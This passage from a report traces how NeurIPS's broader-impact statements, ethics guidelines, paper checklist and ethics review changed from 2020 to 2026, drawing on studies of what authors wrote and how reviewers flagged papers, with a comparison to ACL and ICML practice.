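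The chairs raised the page limit from eight to nine to make room for the new material and encouraged authors to use the space for societal impacts first, but could not make them do so. Ashurst and colleagues point out that any discussion of harm now competed for that page with other material, such as another experiment. In its white paper, published soon afterward, Partnership on AI advised publishers to consider more flexible length limits for this kind of material.

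The effect of this change depended on the length of the discussion. A NeurIPS page holds very roughly 550 words of plain text. The median 2020 statement, at 138 words, would take up a quarter of a page, so the extra page was more than enough room for an ordinary statement. The GPT-3 paper's 4,337-word discussion would fill almost eight of the nine pages. A team with that much to write could move most of it to the supplement, which had no page limit, but reviewers might not read it there. The new limit therefore helped authors with little to write and hurt the few who had studied the consequences in depth. Its main advantage was giving authors a reason to leave out padding.

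The 2020 chairs required the section in the camera-ready version, but the 2021 chairs only encouraged authors to publish the checklist as an appendix to accepted papers (last row of the table). If an author answered "no" to the question about harm, reviewers could see it, but later readers of the paper might not.

### The ethics guidelines

The NeurIPS Board asked Ranzato, as general chair, to form a committee to draft the guidelines. Its members included the AI ethics researchers Kate Crawford, Iason Gabriel and Deborah Raji, the legal scholars Jeanne Fromer and Amanda Levendowski, and the machine learning researchers Alina Beygelzimer and Samy Bengio. Several had already taken part in the argument over the statements. Raji had defended the requirement in the press and helped organize the workshop, and Crawford had co-written the critical study of preprints.

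Bengio and colleagues write that there had previously been "no publicly available guidelines" on which practices or outcomes were ethically relevant to a submission. The 2020 call had given only a few examples. The committee started from guidelines that the conference had shared with its ethics reviewers in 2020 but that authors could not read.

The first part of the guidelines covers negative effects on society. The machine learning journal TMLR adapted the text for its own authors and lists seven harms: injury to living beings, threats to safety or security, human rights violations, damage to people's livelihoods, harmful surveillance, severe environmental damage and harmful deception. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) lists the same seven and adds an eighth, the potential use of methods for the opposite of their intended purpose, such as using drug-discovery software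 to design biochemical weapons. The seven shared harms presumably date from 2021.

Both versions also distinguish harm that comes from a method from harm that comes from an application. If a paper presents a new way to attack AI systems, authors should propose defenses, as computer security researchers normally do. If a harmful application is only a demonstration, authors should replace it, for instance by classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity, and still mention the possible misuse. If the application is inseparable from the contribution, such as reconstructing a person's face from a recording of their voice, authors have to consider whether the merits of the work outweigh its potential harms.

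The second part covers the conduct of the research, especially its use of data about people. Authors should consider whether the data identify anyone, whether those people consented, whether the data contain or worsen bias, and whether an oversight board reviewed any experiments on human subjects. They should not use data sets that the creators have withdrawn. The division into parts improved on the 2020 rules, which had left authors to work out how the ethics of a project differed from its later effects on society.

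The drafters of the guidelines told authors and reviewers what to consider but set no threshold at which a concern should lead to rejection. Bengio and colleagues expected people to disagree about how serious some problems were, thought the disagreement could be productive, and called the guidelines "a living document". This approach is reasonable for a field without settled norms, but an author with a borderline paper still could not predict whether it would be rejected.

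### One paper under both rules

Suppose a paper presents a model that generates realistic faces. The team trained it on photographs from a public website, without asking the people in them, and paid crowdworkers to judge which faces looked real.

Under the 2020 rules, the team could use all eight content pages for the method and results, then add a broader-impact section before the references. It could not plausibly opt out, because the uses of fake faces are easy to foresee. It would have to discuss benefits, such as visual effects in films, and harms, such as fraudulent profiles. The template would also prompt it to consider whether the model worked worse for groups that were rare in the photographs. A 150-word section would be slightly longer than the median. No rule for the statement specifically required the team to mention consent or the crowdworkers' pay, although a reviewer could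 raise either as an ethical concern.

In 2021 the same team would have nine pages and no compulsory impact section. It might put 150 words on fraudulent profiles in the conclusion, answer "yes" to the checklist question on negative effects, and point to that paragraph. This would use a little over a quarter of the extra page. The team would not have to discuss film effects. Following the guidelines, it would also discuss ways to reduce the harm, such as software that detects generated faces.

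The team would now have to answer questions about consent and pay. The consent question was whether the authors had discussed "whether and how" they obtained it. The team could therefore answer "yes" if it admitted in the paper that it had not asked anyone, though a reviewer could still flag the paper for that admission. The team could also answer "no" to the question on negative effects, write nothing about fraud, and use the whole ninth page for experiments. If no reviewer objected and the conference accepted the paper, the team could leave the checklist out of the published version.

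## How the checklist and ethics review have worked since 2021

Once the section was optional, most accepted papers left out societal impact, or at least no longer used the usual words for it. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of it in 768 of the 2,334 papers accepted in 2021, or 32.9 percent.

### What authors wrote when they had a choice

Liu and colleagues' program searched each paper for the first appearance of "broader impact", "broad impact", "societal impact", "social impact" or "negative impact" and extracted the text from there to the next section heading. They compared its output with 72 of the original papers, then read 12 of the 1,566 papers in which it had found nothing. None of the 12 discussed societal impact, but the sample was small. If one in ten of the 1,566 had discussed the subject in other words, a sample of 12 would still miss all of them more than a quarter of the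 time. The Share of all papers that discussed societal impact would then be about 40 percent.

In 2020 about nine in ten accepted papers had a statement that did more than opt out, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the one for 2021. The 2020 count included long explanations of why a paper had no effects to report, which authors could put in the unpublished checklist in 2021. The checklist also covered only harms, so authors who foresaw none had little reason to discuss impacts. These differences explain part of the drop but probably not most of it. Many of the 2020 authors must have written their statements only because they had to.

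Among papers that still discussed broader impacts, the median discussion in the main text was 113 words, slightly shorter than the typical 2020 statement. About a fifth of these papers had the discussion only in the supplement, so most authors kept at least some of it in the main text despite the page limit.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 discussions. In 36 percent of them, authors described positive effects, although the checklist asked about negative ones. Liu and colleagues treat this as a way of downplaying harm. That seems harsh, because nearly all of these authors also discussed harms, and the ethics guidelines had encouraged them to mention benefits.

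The shortage of remedies is better evidence that authors took the exercise lightly. The guidelines asked authors who identified a risk to discuss how to reduce it. Only 26 of the 231 discussions (11 percent) proposed a way to do so, and the authors had carried one out in only five (2.2 percent). One of those five teams worried about the environmental impact of training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and offered its own faster algorithm as the remedy, though that algorithm may well have been the paper's main purpose already.

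More often, authors assigned responsibility to someone else. In 14 percent of the discussions they pointed to malicious users, and in 18 percent to people who might apply the method in unsuitable settings. Others left the matter to practitioners or future work. In a paper on clustering, which means sorting data into groups, the researchers wrote that such methods have known problems with fairness and privacy and that theirs would add no new ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that writing this way may strengthen researchers' belief that they can't control the consequences of their work, but this remains a guess because they studied texts rather than attitudes.

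### The 2021 ethics review

The organizers also expanded the ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". The organizers now wanted every flagged paper assessed for ethical issues, not only those with strong technical reviews, because they thought authors whose papers were likely to be rejected could also use the advice in their next version. This required 105 ethics reviewers, up from 22.

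Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9 percent. The most common reasons were harmful applications (52 papers), privacy and security (51) and research integrity (47). The organizers assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper, and 202 papers received both reviews while 48 received one. Ethics reviewers joined the ordinary discussion of the paper and could exchange comments with the authors, who replied to 31 percent of the reviews.

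In most cases the ethics reviewers found nothing serious enough to prevent publication. The program chairs conditionally accepted eight papers and later made all eight acceptances final. They rejected another paper on ethical grounds because they judged that its authors could not make the necessary changes before the camera-ready deadline. A new track for papers on data sets and benchmarks joined the process late, and its organizers rejected one paper partly for ethical reasons.

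Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Ethics reviewers recommended adding material to the paper in two thirds of the reviews and removing material in only six. Like the authors, they focused more on discussing problems than on reducing them. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in about half of the reviews, and to take steps to reduce it in 27 percent.

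Authors answered 56 of these reviews and were open to at least some of the suggestions each time. One team promised to replace Tiny Images, a collection of photographs that its makers had withdrawn, and explained that it had used the collection only because an earlier published paper had. The promises deserve some caution because authors made them while decisions were still pending, and the sample excludes 215 rejected papers whose reviews stayed private. Nishi and colleagues later found that some authors at ICLR abandoned such concessions after rejection.

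### How reliable the process was

The ethics review depended on ordinary reviewers to flag the right papers, but they rarely agreed on which ones to flag. More than one reviewer flagged the same paper in only eight cases.

A better test comes from an experiment that year, in which the program chairs had two independent committees assess each of 882 papers to measure how consistent reviewing was. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would produce an average overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), and an overlap of three or more only about one time in fifty, so the reviewers were probably reacting to something real in the papers. Even so, when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13 percent of the time. That percentage is very rough because it is based on only three shared papers,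 but it suggests that a different group of reviewers would have replaced most of the 265 flagged papers with different ones.

The ethics reviewers agreed more often. In 61 percent of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer found no ethical issue, and in 42 percent of those cases the other disagreed. The two reviewers therefore disagreed on about 26 percent of the papers. Both found no issue in about 35 percent, and both apparently found an issue in the remaining 39 percent. Overall, they agreed on almost three quarters of the papers, compared with about half if they had given the same mix of answers at random.

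The ethics reviewers had more trouble judging what the authors had written. In about 35 percent of the papers, one reviewer thought the authors had failed to acknowledge the issue and the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately. In 2020, ordinary reviewers without special training had to make much the same judgment about every broader-impact statement.

According to Bengio and colleagues, reviewers wrongly flagged some papers because they disliked them, for instance when the results were poorly presented. Reviewers also wrongly flagged papers for suspected plagiarism, which a different procedure was supposed to handle. The organizers blamed themselves for the plagiarism flags, because they had listed plagiarism as an example on the review form.

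Reviewers also missed papers that used withdrawn data sets, and papers on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. The organizers found some of these late in the process by searching the submissions for keywords, but it is unknown how many others were missed. They recommended that their successors run these searches systematically from the start.

The program chairs accepted 16 percent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions. Some reviewers had flagged papers because they thought the work was bad, so the lower rate does not show that the other flagged papers were rejected on ethical grounds.

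Dropping the separate statement gave authors more flexibility but made more work for ethics reviewers. Reviewers were not required to read whole papers, yet the organizers found that the pointers authors gave in the checklist were not enough to judge whether they had considered the ethical issues. Bengio and colleagues wrote that "designated sections" on negative impact and limitations made the task easier, although a full reading might still be necessary to catch everything.

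### From ethics guidelines to a code of ethics

The number of flagged papers continued to grow. NeurIPS (2023) counted 362 in the main track in 2022 and 395 in 2023, when 396 people served as ethics reviewers. Flags for discrimination, bias or unfairness rose much faster, from 47 to 122. Some of that rise may come from a change to the form. In 2022 reviewers marked 38 papers "I don't know" and named no area for another 80, and the organizers removed both options in 2023.

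NeurIPS later also removed research integrity, which had been a source of error, from its areas for ethics review. Its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) list eight areas, from research on human subjects to environmental impact.

The conference's Code of Ethics dates from April 2023, according to the same document. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji describe the code as the result of "a multi-year effort" to set norms for submissions. They call it an initial version that would change with feedback. Several people who had drafted the 2021 guidelines also contributed to the code.

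In 2021 the drafters mainly gave authors things to consider. Much of the NeurIPS code still does this, but it also contains rules. It excludes research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage. Anyone can report a violation by email, and the conference may bar the authors from presenting the work.

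By 2026 the organizers had added stronger penalties. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to investigate a paper even after publication, revoke its published status and inform the authors' institutions.

### The checklist in 2025 and 2026

In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2025) kept the 2021 rules on where to discuss effects on society, and the organizers repeated them almost word for word in the 2026 handbook. So a broader-impact section is still not compulsory.

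The checklist rules have become much stricter since 2021. In its paper template, NeurIPS (2026) warns that it will reject papers without review if they lack a checklist. Authors must briefly justify every answer, even "n/a", whereas justifications were optional in 2021. They must also publish the final checklist with the paper. In 2025 the organizers already required accepted papers to include the checklist in the PDF.

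In question 10 of the 2026 checklist, headed "Broader impacts", the organizers ask whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". They have thus returned to asking for both, as they did in the 2020 rule. Authors who answer "no" or "n/a" should explain why the work has no societal impact or why the paper does not address it.

The NeurIPS guidance page and the checklist template differ on which impacts authors should discuss. In April 2026 the question on the guidance page still covered only negative impacts, and applied only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". Authors fill in the template, so its wording is what matters in practice. Perhaps the organizers updated one text and forgot the other.

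Like the 2020 chairs, the organizers excuse most general-purpose work. In the template, they explain that researchers who improve image generators could point out the risk of deepfakes, but those who develop a generic method for training neural networks need not mention that it could help people produce deepfakes faster.

Every accepted paper must now include at least a sentence or two on its broader impacts, as part of the checklist. A team that built a face generator, for example, could no longer answer "no" to the question about broader impacts without giving a reason, and readers could see that answer. The team could still give a weak reason and not mention in the paper itself that the generator could be used for fraud, because a "no" is still generally not grounds for rejection.

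Researchers could use the published checklists to count how authors answer question 10, but the 2021 count by Liu and colleagues is still the most informative. The organizers have also studied whether software can help authors fill in the checklist. In a 2024 trial, authors submitted 234 papers to an assistant based on a large language model, and 78 answered a survey afterward. NeurIPS concluded that such a tool can help authors with scientific rigor but should probably not replace human reviewers. The survey measured what authors thought of the assistant but not whether they became more candid about harm.

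### Ethics review in 2026

In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as "a second round of review", mainly for papers that the program committee flags. Each volunteer assesses up to five papers in July or early August and recommends ways to reduce the risks. The ordinary reviewers and chairs decide whether to accept the paper. The organizers write that ethics review is "not a disciplinary or punitive process", but that they may reject a paper in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases, they gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

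Under the 2026 review form, reviewers should request an ethics review only for a concern that would justify rejection if it proved correct, which is a stricter standard than the educational aim of 2021 would suggest. If they are already certain of a serious problem, they should explain it in their own review and alert the area chair instead of requesting an ethics review. This should reduce the number of trivial flags. It also means that authors whose papers have smaller problems are less likely to get expert advice, and that the clearest violations may never reach an ethics expert.

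Ethical concerns can now affect a paper's overall score. In 2020 the chairs told reviewers to keep the two separate. On the 2026 form, a paper can receive one of the two highest scores only if it has "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and unaddressed considerations can justify the lowest score.

The NeurIPS handbook gives a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications", meaning possible harmful uses of a method that also has legitimate ones, as an example of a clear ethical concern. Reviewers and chairs then have to decide whether to ask for a revision or to reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it elsewhere. In 2020 the chairs had promised not to reject a paper solely because of its broader-impact section, but in 2026 the rules allow a paper to be rejected for not discussing an obvious danger. The handbook also tells reviewers, as in 2021, to reward authors for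 openness about harm, so authors whose work is risky now have more reason to be candid.

Outsiders will find it harder to check how ethics review works. In 2021 the ethics reviews of all accepted papers were public, which made Liu and colleagues' study possible. In 2026 authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers, and those with the most critical reviews have the least reason to do so.

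### What other conferences chose

Computational linguists adopted the checklist quickly. The program chairs of NAACL 2022 helped adapt it for ACL Rolling Review. In NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, they explained that earlier chairs had wanted ethics flags to be more consistent and to come earlier in reviewing, a problem NeurIPS had also run into in 2021. ACL Rolling Review requires authors to say whether they discussed "any potential risks", and it rejects submissions without review if authors systematically fail to justify their answers or point to the relevant sections.

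The Association for Computational Linguistics also publishes the completed checklist with every accepted paper, starting with EMNLP 2025 and continuing at its later conferences, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

ICML combined NeurIPS's two approaches. It based its paper guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist, including the question about negative effects on society, and also asked authors for an impact statement, supplying the ready-made sentence that amused Hullman (ICML, 2024).
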